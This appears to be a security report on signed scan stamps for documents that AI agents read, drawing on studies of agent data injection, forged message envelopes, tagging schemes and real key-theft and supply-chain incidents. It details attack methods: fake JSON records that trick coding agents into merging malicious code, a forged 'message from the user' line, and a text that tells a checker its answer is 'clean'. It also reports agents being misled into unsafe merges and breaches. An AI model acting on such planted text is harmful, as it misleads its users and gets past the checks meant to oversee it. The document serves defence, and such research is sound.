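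A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what should come next. Verifying a stamp, by contrast, requires a program to hash the exact bytes of the file and then do arithmetic on very large numbers with the checker's public key. The hash function SHA-256 splits a file into 64-byte blocks and runs 64 rounds of calculation on each, so a 100-kilobyte invoice takes about 100,000 rounds, and every round must be exact.

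A model reading a stamp does none of this. A genuine signature is a string of random-looking characters, and it looks no different from characters an attacker typed at random. The same is true of the digest and the one-time number.

The model could call a program that verifies signatures, but it would only pass on the program's answer. The model also decides whether to call the program, and its context may include text saying that the signatures have already been verified.

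Wording, however, does affect a model. Most of the monitors in Hu's experiments treated an unverified claim of authorisation much like a verified one. A sentence that claims authorisation can therefore work like a stamp, and an attacker can write one without breaking any cryptography.

### In-band and out-of-band stamps

An in-band stamp sits in the text the model reads. An out-of-band stamp travels separately, for example in a message header or a database record, and ordinary code verifies it. The two differ mainly in who can write them. Anyone who can get text in front of the model can write an in-band stamp, including the supplier, an attacker using the supplier's mailbox, and whoever runs a website the agent visits.

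Signing an in-band stamp adds no protection if only the model reads it. A signed stamp can still be safe in the message body, where the hygiene stamp patent also allowed stamps, if code extracts it, verifies it and deletes it before the model runs, which in effect makes it an out-of-band stamp.

Mail servers faced the same problem with records of origin, and their remedy applies here because in both cases a later program relies on the written result of an earlier check. The receiving server writes the results of its origin tests in a header called Authentication-Results, which filters and mail programs read later. Before sending a message, a spammer can add a header with the same name and write in it that every test passed.

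*Authentication-Results Header Field* (Kucherawy, 2019), the internet standard for this header, has a section on removing copies that a message already carries. A server at an organisation's border deletes any such header marked as coming from inside that organisation, unless the message came directly from another trusted server. The server has to do this before it runs its own tests, or it will delete the genuine results too.

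Exchange protected its antivirus stamp in the same way. Deletion works well for headers because code can find them all by their fixed name and place. A claim in the text of an invoice is harder to find because it can appear in any language, in a table, a footer or an image. A filter that deleted every mention of scanning would also damage genuine security reports. Deletion at the border also doesn't help when a hijacked agent inside the company writes the claim into shared memory.

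### Planted data that passes for metadata

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader version of this forgery. It divides the data an agent receives into trusted data, which a tool generates itself, and untrusted data, which outsiders can write. When a tool fetches an email, for example, the sender's address and message number are trusted because the mail service supplies them, while the subject and body are untrusted because the sender writes them. A scan result added by the gateway would count as trusted data.

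In the best-known form of prompt injection, the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction. In agent data injection, it treats that text as trusted data. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, and let $\|$ mean that one text contains the other. A successful attack gives

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T,\ D_U \| D_A)\big) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T \| D_A,\ D_U)\big).$$

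The left side shows what the agent's software sends to the model, with the attacker's text inside the untrusted part. The right side shows what the model acts as if it had received. The agent still does the task its user set, such as paying this week's invoices, but uses facts the attacker supplied.

The attack exploits a difference in how parsers and models read data. Agents often receive data in JSON, where quotation marks and braces show where each field begins and ends. If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the mail tool puts a backslash in front of it to mark it as ordinary text. A parser always follows that rule, so it reads the whole body as one field. A model isn't bound by the rule, so if the body contains text shaped like a second email, with its own sender, the model may treat that text as a separate email despite the backslashes.

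The forged punctuation doesn't have to be correct. In JSON tests on GPT-5.2, 41.8 per cent of attacks succeeded with backslashed quotation marks, 43.3 per cent with curly ones, and 38.8 per cent with dollar signs instead of quotation marks. Whether the fake record was complete mattered more. Attacks with complete records succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of JSON tests, depending on the model, and those with incomplete records in 11.8 to 20.0 per cent.

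Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a benchmark of 157 cases based on data such as calendars, emails, code-hosting comments and web pages. They asked the models simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, and counted an attack as successful if the answer used the planted data. On web pages, the success rate ranged from 33.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The web attacks could use the real punctuation because the tools that summarise pages for agents don't mark it as ordinary text. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

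One attack on real products comes very close to forging a check stamp. A developer asks a coding agent to review a proposed change to a program and merge it if it is safe. The attacker has hidden harmful code in the change and planted a fake record in the change's description, making it look as though the agent has already fetched the code and received something harmless. The agent reviews the harmless code from the fake record, then merges the actual change with the harmful code in it. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

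All three asked the user to approve the merge, but this gave little protection because their explanations relied on the same fake record. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

### Which defences helped

Choi and colleagues then tested defences on an agent running GPT-5.2, using 96 tasks from AgentDojo, 108 data injection attacks and 935 instruction attacks. The instruction attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with no added defence and at most 0.7 per cent with any of the defences, which suggests that training already makes the model resistant to them. Data injection succeeded much more often.

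| Defence | How it works | Data injection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One agent makes a plan, and others carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Genuine fields carry a random ending | 28.7% |
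| CaMeL, no policy | One model plans, and another without tools reads outside data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Code also tracks where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit the actions the agent may take | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The tracking also covers indirect influence | 0% |

The classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 data injection attacks. A gateway using it could give a genuine clean stamp to an invoice that contains a forged stamp. AlignmentCheck did little better on the data injection attacks. It allowed 94 and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of the 14.

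Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the undefended agent. The agent completed 81.4 per cent with Progent and 83.3 per cent with random field names. The normal version of CaMeL might perform better than its results in the table, because a software bug dropped trust labels when the second model extracted a value. A company might avoid much of the drop in completed tasks by applying strict tracking only to the most important values, such as account numbers.

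Choi and colleagues also tried stripping all untrusted text of punctuation that could be mistaken for structure, which is the closest equivalent of deleting mail headers at the border. In tests on the models alone, this cut the attacks' success rate to at most 3.0 per cent on JSON and 26.7 per cent on web pages. Forged mail headers can be deleted without comparable harm, but web addresses and file paths need the punctuation that was stripped, so the models got more harmless questions wrong. Accuracy fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent on JSON, and from at least 97.8 per cent to 67–81 per cent on web pages.

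### Warning labels and forged envelopes

A company could also label each outside message with an instruction for the model to distrust it. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested such labels on messages sent between agents over A2A, a standard protocol for agent communication. In the attack, one agent asks another to install a tool that would send back a secret file. The test used a decoy file.

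The experiment varied the strength of the label on a message and whether its envelope, the surrounding information about its source, was genuine or forged. The weak label mentioned only that the message had arrived over A2A. The strong label described the sender as another agent and included an instruction to treat the message as untrusted, and the agent's standing instructions repeated the warning. To forge the envelope, the attacker added one line before the request claiming that the message came directly from the user.

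Han ran each of the four combinations 20 times on three agent programs with five models, 1,200 runs in total. A run counted as a breach if the model failed to refuse the request, even if the agent's other safeguards then blocked the action. The table shows breach rates as percentages, each based on 100 runs. It also includes separate runs without a label on two of the programs.

| Agent program | No label, genuine | Weak label, genuine | Weak label, forged | Strong label, genuine | Strong label, forged |
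|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74 | 42 | 49 | 13 | 52 |
| OpenClaw | 84 | 69 | 86 | 28 | 23 |
| Hermes | – | 72 | 71 | 34 | 52 |

With a genuine envelope, the strong label cut the breach rate by 61 percentage points on Claude Code and 56 on OpenClaw. The true effect may be smaller, because the runs without a label took place at a different time. In a follow-up that alternated unlabeled and weakly labeled runs within a single day, the weak label's benefit shrank from 32 to 17 points on Claude Code and from 15 to 10 on OpenClaw. Neither smaller difference was statistically significant. Han therefore draws conclusions only about the direction of the effect.

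Forging the envelope weakened the strong label. Across all three programs, the breach rate rose from 25 to 42 per cent under the strong label, and from 61 to 69 per cent under the weak one. Han's statistical model expresses this as an interaction odds ratio:

$$\frac{\text{effect of forgery on the odds of a breach, strong label}}{\text{effect of forgery on the odds of a breach, weak label}} = 2.10$$

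The ratio would be 1 if forgery had the same effect under both labels. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.98 ($p = 0.022$), so there is reasonable evidence that forgery weakens the strong label, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The strong label still did better overall against forged envelopes than the weak label did against genuine ones.

The effect varied widely between programs. On Claude Code, one forged line raised the breach rate from 13 to 52 per cent, even with the warning in place. On OpenClaw it made no clear difference. Han attributes successful forgeries to role confusion, in which a model infers where a message comes from by how it sounds. The experiment can't show which part of each program caused the different results, and a forgery adapted to the label might work better than a single fixed line.

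An agent's memory of similar requests had an even larger effect than the labels. In another 320 runs with one model, Han gave agents a record of an earlier task of the same type. A remembered success raised the breach rate from 40 to 81 per cent, while a remembered failure lowered it to 6 per cent. On Claude Code with a strong label and a genuine envelope, a remembered success raised the rate from 10 to 80 per cent, though each figure comes from only 20 runs. A payment agent that remembers paying a similar invoice without trouble could likewise give too little weight to a warning on the next one.

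The strong label also sometimes stopped harmless work. When Han asked agents to register a simple calculator tool, the model glm-5.3 on Claude Code completed all 20 attempts without the label and none with it. On OpenClaw, the label didn't reduce the number of tasks completed.

Han warns that these results don't extend to envelopes with cryptographic authentication. If code verifies who sent a message, a line of text naming a different sender can't change the outcome of that check. The experiments show how models respond to unverified claims about a message's source.

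### Tags with hashes and random endings

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a security framework that puts cryptographic hashes in the prompt. Software wraps each user request and tool result in a pair of tags, and each tag contains a short hash of the content and its source. Before the model reads the text, code can recompute the hash and reject the text if the hashes don't match.

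That check is secure only with a secret key, and Neelou and colleagues compare it to signing web requests with HMAC, a common type of MAC. The hashes in their examples have eight hexadecimal characters, so there are about 4.3 billion possible values. If the hash uses no key, an attacker with an ordinary computer could try that many harmful texts within hours, looking for one with the same hash as a harmless text.

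Once the text reaches the model, the hash is only a string of characters that the model can't recompute. Several other parts of A2AS depend on how the model responds. Tags mark outside content, and the prompt includes instructions to distrust it. Neelou and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that models may interpret these instructions differently and that small models may not follow them reliably.

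One A2AS example is an invoice with a hidden instruction that replaces the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The hash helps a later investigation by identifying exactly what arrived, but the software computes a valid hash for a poisoned invoice just as it does for a clean one. The example also includes a policy that a person must confirm bank accounts. That is a good rule, but A2AS puts such policies in the prompt, where the injection may override them. The payment software should enforce the rule itself. The example also uses a certificate to limit the agent to reading, which is a stronger measure because code outside the model enforces it.

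Random tags solve a narrower problem. Bedrock Guardrails, a service from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, filters the text that goes into and out of language models. AWS says developers should put tags around the user's text so that the filter checks only that text for attacks, and not the developer's own instructions. If the tags never change, an attacker can include the closing tag in their text, and the filter won't check anything after it.

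AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* therefore recommends a new random ending for the tag in every request. The ending can have 1 to 20 letters and digits. An attacker could guess a one-character ending fairly easily, because there are at most 62 possibilities, but a ten-character ending has more than 800 million billion. The software chooses the ending after the supplier's invoice arrives, so the invoice's author can't know which ending to write.

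This works because the filter is a program that can look for an exact match. The random ending shows where the developer placed the boundary, but not whether the text inside is clean or has changed, so it can't replace a stamp.

Choi and colleagues tested defences that rely on the model to notice the random ending. In JSON, they added a random ending to every genuine field name and told the model to trust only those fields. Attacks then succeeded at most 3.0 per cent of the time. On web pages, random labels for buttons and links cut the success rate to zero when the attacker didn't know the labels, but attacks succeeded 60 to 100 per cent of the time when the attacker guessed them correctly. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent that already used random labels, resisted an attack that worked on three other web agents.

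The 28.7 per cent of attacks that still succeeded against the full agent mostly added a fake item to a list, such as an extra payment in a transaction history. When the agent added up the payments, it included the fake one, even though that entry had the wrong ending. An agent that counts how many checkers have passed an invoice could make the same mistake.

### When the claimed identity is genuine

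A model can also give too much weight to a claim that is true. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which an orchestrator agent assigns work to four others. The orchestrator sees a label for each of the four, such as the name of its model or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. In every task, one of the four has a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions.

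When the family labels were accurate, the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks. When the researchers reversed them, the figure rose to 74.6 per cent. The reversal may not explain the whole increase, because in the paper's examples the mix of models behind the four agents also changed.

Mao and colleagues then tested a remedy that proves the displayed identities are genuine. With the one orchestrator model they tried, it raised the end-of-task harm score in all three agent programs, from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4, and from 16.7 to 16.9. The last change is too small to mean much. Hiding the identities improved results in 20 of 24 comparisons across all the measures, although the harm score rose slightly in two of the three programs.

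Proof of identity didn't make the risky agent's advice any safer, but it may have made the orchestrator more willing to rely on that advice. Similarly, a genuine note that the gateway has scanned an invoice might lead a payment agent's model to treat the account number as confirmed, even though the gateway looked only for injections. This is an inference, since the study didn't test check stamps, but the possibility is a reason to keep even genuine stamps out of the model's view.

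### Code decides before the model reads

The extraction agent already runs its verification steps in the safest order. Ordinary code decides what may happen to the invoice before the model sees any of it, so a claim in the invoice's text can't affect that decision. This means nobody has to build a filter that recognises every possible forgery.

The model also shouldn't decide whether a scan is necessary or has already happened. The attack on the coding agents worked because the model relied on its own context to tell whether it had seen the code. The merge tool could instead check a log kept by the agent's software and block the merge until the agent has fetched that exact version. For invoices, the payment tool would block the payment unless its code had found a valid stamp or a completed scan for the exact text in use.

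The code should enforce its decision by limiting what the agent can do. If an invoice is "not checked", the payment tool stays off, whatever the model concludes from reading the invoice. A strong "untrusted" label can still help as a second layer of defence, if the company accepts that some harmless requests will fail. A "verified" label in the text is less useful, because the code has already made the decision and an attacker can copy the wording.

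Suppose an invoice bypasses the gateway but contains a false statement that the gateway has scanned it. The extraction agent's code finds no stamp in the header and sends the invoice to the scanner, which inspects the statement along with the rest of the text. The scanner may still miss the false statement, so the comparison with the supplier register remains necessary.

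## Valid signatures on bad content: stolen keys and hijacked checkers

That invoice still went to the scanner because its false claim carried no signature. If an attacker can get a signature from the gateway's real key, the extraction agent's code finds a stamp in the right place that passes every test, and sends the poisoned invoice straight to the model.

An attacker can get a valid signature on bad content in three ways. They can steal the key and sign stamps on their own computer. They can send the content to a stamping service that signs whatever it receives. Or they can take over the checker and make it report that the content is clean. Replacing the key stops a thief who has no other access, but it doesn't fix a service that signs everything or a hijacked checker.

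The cases below come from software publishing, login systems, email and vulnerability scanning. They apply to check stamps because in each one, people or programs relied on something that passed every authenticity test they ran.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites. Developers download them from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. The malicious versions came through the project's own release process, with valid signed records of where they had been built.

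TanStack builds its packages on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on temporary machines. TanStack's *Postmortem*, written the same day, describes the attack step by step.

1. On 10 May, the attacker copied one of TanStack's repositories, gave the copy an unrelated name so that it wouldn't show up in searches, and added a harmful script.
2. The next morning, the attacker proposed a change to the real repository. A TanStack script that measures package sizes ran automatically, without a maintainer's approval, and at 11:11 it ran the attacker's code.
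3. That code put poisoned files into a cache, a store of components that later runs reuse to save time. GitHub Actions saved them at 11:29, under the exact name that the release process would look up.
4. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it. The poisoned cache remained.
5. At 19:15, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change, which started the release process. It loaded the cache and ran the attacker's program.
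6. The program searched the machine's memory and found a temporary token that identified the run as TanStack's release process. It used the token to publish directly to npm. A second run, started by another harmless change, did the same six minutes later.

The measuring script's author had foreseen part of this risk and given strangers' code read-only permissions. But that setting doesn't control writes to the cache, which strangers' proposals shared with official releases. When TanStack published its account, it had not yet confirmed from the logs that the measuring script had used the cache this way.

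The attacker's code had broken the tests, so both release runs failed and skipped their own publishing step, but the packages were already on npm.

Anyone who installed one of these versions ran a program that collected passwords and access keys, sent them to the attacker, and republished the victim's packages with the same code inside. According to SLSA, the attack spread to more than 170 packages.

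An outside researcher reported the problem at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert system of its own to catch it. Its maintainers couldn't remove most of the malicious versions because npm doesn't let anyone withdraw a package that others depend on, so they had to wait for npm's staff. TanStack considers itself lucky that the attacker broke the tests, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

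### What the signed records proved

Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build platform did not meet Level 3.

npm's build records reach Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and an authenticated record. Level 3 adds isolation. One build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's secrets, or affect the environment of a later build. The attack broke all three rules, and SLSA argues that a platform that enforced them would have blocked it at the cache.

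The argument is sound, but it wouldn't have helped a developer who verified the record that evening. SLSA acknowledges that a receiver who checked for the expected builder, repository and release process would have found all three. The record was accurate, but Level 2 and Level 3 differed in how the platform worked, which a receiver had to learn from another source.

These attestations recorded only where the packages came from. No checker had examined the packages and passed them as clean, so the TanStack case is not evidence about how often scanners miss malware.

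The TanStack case suggests keeping the power to sign away from the machine that handles untrusted input. A mail gateway's scanner opens strangers' files all day, much as TanStack's measuring script ran strangers' code. Suppose a malformed PDF exploits a bug in the scanner's PDF reader. If the scanner keeps its working files between scans, the attacker can leave a file behind that changes the verdict on the next invoice. If the signing key is in the same machine's memory, the attacker may be able to steal it. The gateway should therefore scan each document in a fresh environment, delete that environment afterwards, and keep the key somewhere else.

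SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes. A gateway could raise a similar alert for any stamp whose scan crashed or never ran.

Since then, GitHub, which runs both npm and GitHub Actions, has stopped less trusted runs from writing to a cache that other runs share. TanStack removed the automatic trigger and switched off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. Its builds take longer without the caches.

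### A stolen key

In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts using forged login tokens. Microsoft's login system gives each user a token, a signed statement of who they are, and its mail servers let in anyone who presents a valid one. The group had obtained one signing key, which was enough to make its own valid tokens.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government panel's report, links the group to China. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The first known access was on 15 May. Microsoft invalidated the key 40 days later, on 24 June, and still didn't know how the group had obtained the key when the report was published.

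Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them after that work contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old.

The key was also meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place, without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. As a result, its business mail servers accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

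A thief with the gateway's key would have similar freedom, because most fields in a check stamp give no protection against this. The thief can enter any intended receiver, a fresh issue time, an expiry next week and a new one-time number, then sign the result. Each receiver's own list of trusted keys is what limits the thief. The list can restrict a key to certain purposes and should also give the date it stops working.

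The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security team had written an alert based on a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft at the time supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft later found that its identity system had never issued the tokens used in the intrusion. A gateway can similarly check whether each stamp its receivers accept matches a scan it ran.

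### A service that signs too freely

In 2024, attackers sent millions of emails a day with valid signatures from Disney, Nike, IBM and other companies without stealing any of their keys. Guardio Labs' *EchoSpoofing* traces the emails to Proofpoint, which filters and forwards mail for large organisations. Customers had given Proofpoint their DKIM keys so its servers could sign their outgoing mail.

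Many customers also used Office 365, Microsoft's hosted mail service, and had told Proofpoint to accept mail from it. The standard setting identified Office 365 by its servers' internet addresses, which all of Microsoft's mail customers share. An attacker could write a message with a Disney sender address and relay it to Proofpoint through an unrelated Office 365 account. Proofpoint then signed the message with Disney's key, and Gmail verified the signature and accepted it.

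Guardio Labs estimates an average of 3 million such emails a day from January 2024, with peaks of 14 million. Replacing the keys would not have helped, because Proofpoint would have signed the next message with the new keys. To stop the emails, Proofpoint had to check which Office 365 customer had sent each one, using a header that Microsoft's servers add.

DKIM signatures record origin and stamps record scan results, but a stamping service can fail in the same way. Suppose the gateway's signing program accepts a digest and the word "clean" from anything on the company network. The summariser, or malware on an accountant's laptop, could then submit a poisoned invoice's digest and get a valid stamp. Checking that the request comes from inside the network is no better than checking that an email comes from Office 365. The signing program should sign only the results of scans it started.

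### A hijacked scanner

Trivy is a widely used open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities, so it resembles a check stamp's checker more closely than the systems in the other cases do. On 19 March 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Trivy and took over two add-ons that run Trivy on GitHub Actions. Microsoft (2026) describes the three compromises as simultaneous.

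*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, reports that attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels in Trivy's main add-on to their own code. That code stole any passwords and keys it could find before running the genuine scan, so the results looked normal and users noticed nothing. Aqua Security contained this attack about three hours after it began.

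The attackers seem to have wanted credentials, and Aqua Security doesn't report any falsified scan results. But anyone who controls a scanner's code can make it report whatever they like, and can also steal a stamping key stored where the scanner runs.

The redirected labels are a problem for the "checker identity and version" field. A user who asked for a familiar version of the add-on got the attackers' code under the same label, and a stamp naming that version would have looked ordinary. Recording a digest of the scanner's program would be safer, as long as the signing program computes it, because a hijacked scanner could supply the digest of the original program.

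Trivy also shows how replacing a stolen key can fail. The attackers first broke in during late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the team didn't revoke the old credentials all at once, so an attacker with one that still worked could have read the new ones. The attackers were back inside on 22 March, three days after the main attack. A company whose stamping key is stolen has to cut off the attacker's access before it issues a new key.

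### Keeping the key away from the model

A checker built on a language model can also be manipulated by the text it inspects, because it reads an invoice rather than just comparing it with a list, as a pattern matcher does. An attacker might write in the invoice that the document is a sample from the scanner's own test set and that the correct answer is "clean".

If the model can also call a signing tool, an attacker who fools it with one sentence could get an invoice through and also have the model sign a second digest hidden in the text or set an expiry date ten years away. The company can prevent this by splitting the gateway into a model that judges the content and a small conventional program that signs.

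1. The signing program prepares the invoice, computes its digest and notes which parts it is about to send for scanning.
2. It starts a new conversation with the model, which has no key, no tools and no network connection, and sends it those parts.
3. It accepts only two answers, CLEAN or INJECTION. If it gets anything else, even "CLEAN" followed by an explanation, it issues no stamp.
4. If the answer is CLEAN, it fills in the other eight fields itself and signs.

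If a scanner gives a score, the program can likewise accept only a whole number from 0 to 100 and apply the threshold itself. The model's reasons can go into a log for human investigators. They shouldn't go into the stamp, because an attacker may have influenced the wording and another model might read it later.

The model should judge each invoice in a separate conversation. If it judges ten at once to save money, a sentence in one invoice can change the verdicts on the other nine.

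With this design, a successful attack can change only the verdict on the attacker's own document. The design doesn't make that verdict more reliable, and the real miss rate may be higher than the one the company measured in testing. If the company uses a model that anyone can rent, an attacker can privately test hundreds of wordings against it and send only one that works.

### How far one stolen key reaches

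The damage from a stolen key depends on how many receivers accept it and how many stamps each one accepts before the key stops working. If $n$ is the number of receivers, $r$ the number of stamps each can accept in a day, and $T$ the number of days between the theft and the moment the receivers reject the key, the reach is

$$R = n \times r \times T.$$

Suppose the extraction agent and the payment agent can each handle 400 stamped invoices a day, and the company takes ten days to notice the theft and revoke the key. The reach is 2 × 400 × 10 = 8,000 acceptances, or 4,000 invoices accepted once by each agent. This is an upper limit, because genuine invoices take up some of the capacity and the payment agent should stop many of the forgeries when it compares them with the supplier register.

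The table varies the assumptions.

| Arrangement | Receivers | Stamps per receiver per day | Days until rejection | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, theft noticed after 10 days | 2 | 400 | 10 | 8,000 |
| One key, noticed after 40 days, as with Storm-0558 | 2 | 400 | 40 | 32,000 |
| One key that a vendor uses for 50 such companies | 100 | 400 | 10 | 400,000 |
| A new key every day | 2 | 400 | 1 | 800 |
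| Four scanners with their own keys, each for a quarter of the invoices | 2 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 |
| One key, with accepted stamps compared to scans every hour | 2 | 400 | 1/24 | 33 |

The third row gives the strongest reason to ask a scanning vendor whether it uses a separate key for each customer. The last row assumes that the company revokes the key as soon as the comparison fails and that both agents learn of the revocation immediately.

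### Remedies and what they cost

Replacing short-lived keys by hand is risky, as Microsoft's outage showed. Automated replacement takes little effort once the company has set it up, but the program that approves each new key becomes the most valuable target, and stamping stops if it goes offline. Short-lived keys also give little protection against an attacker who is already inside. The TanStack attacker stole a temporary token and published the first packages less than five minutes after the release run began.

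With one key per checker, the company can revoke a single key and keep the other checkers working. But a stolen key has the smaller reach shown in the table only if receivers check that the key covers the invoice. If they accept any of the four keys for any invoice, a thief with one key can forge stamps for all 400 invoices a day. The extra work is mostly administrative, since every receiver needs an accurate list of which invoices each key covers.

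A stronger measure is to require stamps from two independent signers. If each key has a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.04 per cent. If the same administrator's password opens both machines, the chance of losing both rises to close to 2 per cent. SLSA recommends a similar arrangement for software, where outside parties rebuild a package on their own machines. A poisoned cache at the original project wouldn't affect their builds, and if builds are exactly repeatable, a difference between the two results would reveal the tampering.

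Two signers help against a hijacked checker only if each runs its own scan with different software. A second signer that only confirms the first one's stamp costs less and protects against a stolen key, but it would also confirm a false verdict. Two full scans double the cost of scanning and make outages more common. If each signer is available 99.5 per cent of the time, both are available only 99 per cent of the time.

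A log of issued stamps can expose key theft. The gateway adds every stamp it issues to a list that a separate operator runs and nobody can edit unnoticed. Receivers refuse any stamp that isn't on the list, so a thief has to log each forged stamp, where the gateway can find it. A public log also lets customers and auditors look for forged entries. But it reveals how many documents the company handles, and its digests could give away content that is easy to guess, so a log shared only with receivers and an auditor may suit invoices better.

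The log doesn't stop the first forged stamps, because the thief can use them before anyone compares the records. A payment agent can avoid this by waiting until the next comparison is complete. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating software components, has used a similar delay since July 2026. By default, it waits until a new release is at least three days old before proposing a routine update. The outside researcher reported TanStack's malicious versions within about half an hour, so even a much shorter delay would have kept them out. An hour's delay is acceptable for most invoices, but usually not for a chat agent answering a customer.

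A log doesn't help against a hijacked checker, because every false stamp matches a scan that took place. To detect a signing service that signs requests it should refuse, the company has to compare the log with a record of scans that the service can't write to, not just with the service's own list of requests.

For the invoice pipeline, the company should first separate the signing program from the model, which costs little and limits what a hijacked model can do. Changing keys daily and comparing against the log hourly would then cut the number of invoices accepted under a stolen key from thousands to a few dozen. A second scanner with its own key is expensive to run on every invoice, but the company could require one for payments above about £10,000, where a single false stamp could cost more than a year of extra scans.

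## Old stamps: scanner updates, expiry, recall and reuse

A company can keep its stamping key secure and still accept a stamp it should refuse, because a stamp records only what one version of a checker found on one day. The gateway scanned the supplier's invoice on Monday 9 March, and the stamp may be out of date in any of four ways by the time the payment agent reads it.

- The checker has improved. On Wednesday, the scanner's makers teach it to recognise instructions hidden in PDF form fields, which Monday's version couldn't detect.
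- The rules have changed. The scanner is the same, but the company lowers the score at which it raises an alarm from 80 to 60. The invoice scored 70, so it passed on Monday and would fail today.
- Somebody has found the invoice harmful. An investigator traces a wrong payment back to it, although the scanner still passes it.
- Somebody presents the stamp for a use the gateway never intended, such as a payment that relies on the quick scan for the search index. This can happen even if the stamp is only an hour old.

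Scanning again updates a stamp issued before the scanner was improved. It also works when the threshold changes, but if the stamp records the score of 70 instead of just "clean", receivers can apply the new threshold without another scan. If the scanner still passes a harmful invoice, the company has to withdraw the stamp. Misuse has little to do with a stamp's age, so the receiver has to check who and what the stamp was for.

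### The version rule

ScanMail, Trend Micro's virus scanner for Exchange, had a feature called Trust Scan. According to Trend Micro's *About Trust Scan*, ScanMail adds scan information to each message on the Edge or Hub server. When the message reaches the Mailbox server, ScanMail scans it again only if there was no earlier scan or if that scan used an older engine (the scanning program) or pattern file (its list of known viruses). This is stricter than the rule in Microsoft's hygiene stamp patent, which ignored the age of the virus signatures.

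The same rule can work for an injection scanner, with the model in place of the engine and its instructions in place of the pattern file. But a Mailbox server can identify the newest version because it runs ScanMail itself. The payment agent has no scanner, so it will keep accepting stamps from version 4.2 unless somebody tells it that version 4.3 is out. The company therefore has to sign a minimum accepted version and send it to every receiver.

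Trust Scan also assumes that a newer version catches everything an older one did. That is reasonable for a virus scanner whose makers keep adding patterns, but a new language model may catch more injections overall and still miss some that the old one caught. Before raising the minimum version, the company should test the new checker on attacks the old model caught. A clean verdict from the new version also shouldn't erase an earlier "injection found".

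### What frequent updates cost

Under the version rule, each update makes every existing stamp out of date. Forefront had two settings for handling this on servers that stored mail. One rescanned a stored file when somebody next opened it. Another started a background scan after every update. Microsoft pointed out that engine updates were frequent, so this second setting meant repeated background scans of large mail stores.

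A fault in Exchange 2010 made its background scanner rescan stored messages that the Hub server had already stamped, instead of skipping them. Microsoft traced the problem to a setting called BackgroundScanningIgnoreStamp. A value of 0 meant that the scanner should skip stamped messages, but Exchange didn't explicitly set that value when it started the background scan. Microsoft later released a correction.

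This fault wasted computing power but didn't let any virus through. The opposite fault, accepting stamps of any age, would be more dangerous. It would also be harder to notice, because the server would run faster than usual.

### One-day and thirty-day expiry

An expiry date limits how long every stamp is valid, even if the receiver hasn't been notified of a scanner update. A later date reduces repeat scanning but lets attacks that the scanner missed go longer without another check.

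Suppose a company keeps 100,000 stamped documents, and 100 of them contain an attack that the old scanner missed. The updated scanner can detect 40 of these, but receivers that check only the expiry date will accept those 40 documents until their stamps expire. The other 60 will pass the new scan too and get new stamps.

Let $E$ be the life of a stamp in days, with expiry dates spread evenly over that period. The gateway rescans $100{,}000/E$ documents a day. After $t$ days, the number of detectable attacks that still have a valid stamp is

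$$D(t) = 40\left(1 - \frac{t}{E}\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le E.$$

Counting one harmful document accepted for one day as one document-day, the total exposure is

$$\int_0^E D(t)\,dt = 20E.$$

With one-day expiry, the exposure is 20 document-days and the gateway does 100,000 rescans a day, compared with 600 document-days and about 3,333 rescans a day with thirty-day expiry. Over 30 days, the shorter expiry requires 2.9 million more scans and avoids 580 document-days of exposure, or 5,000 extra scans for each document-day avoided.

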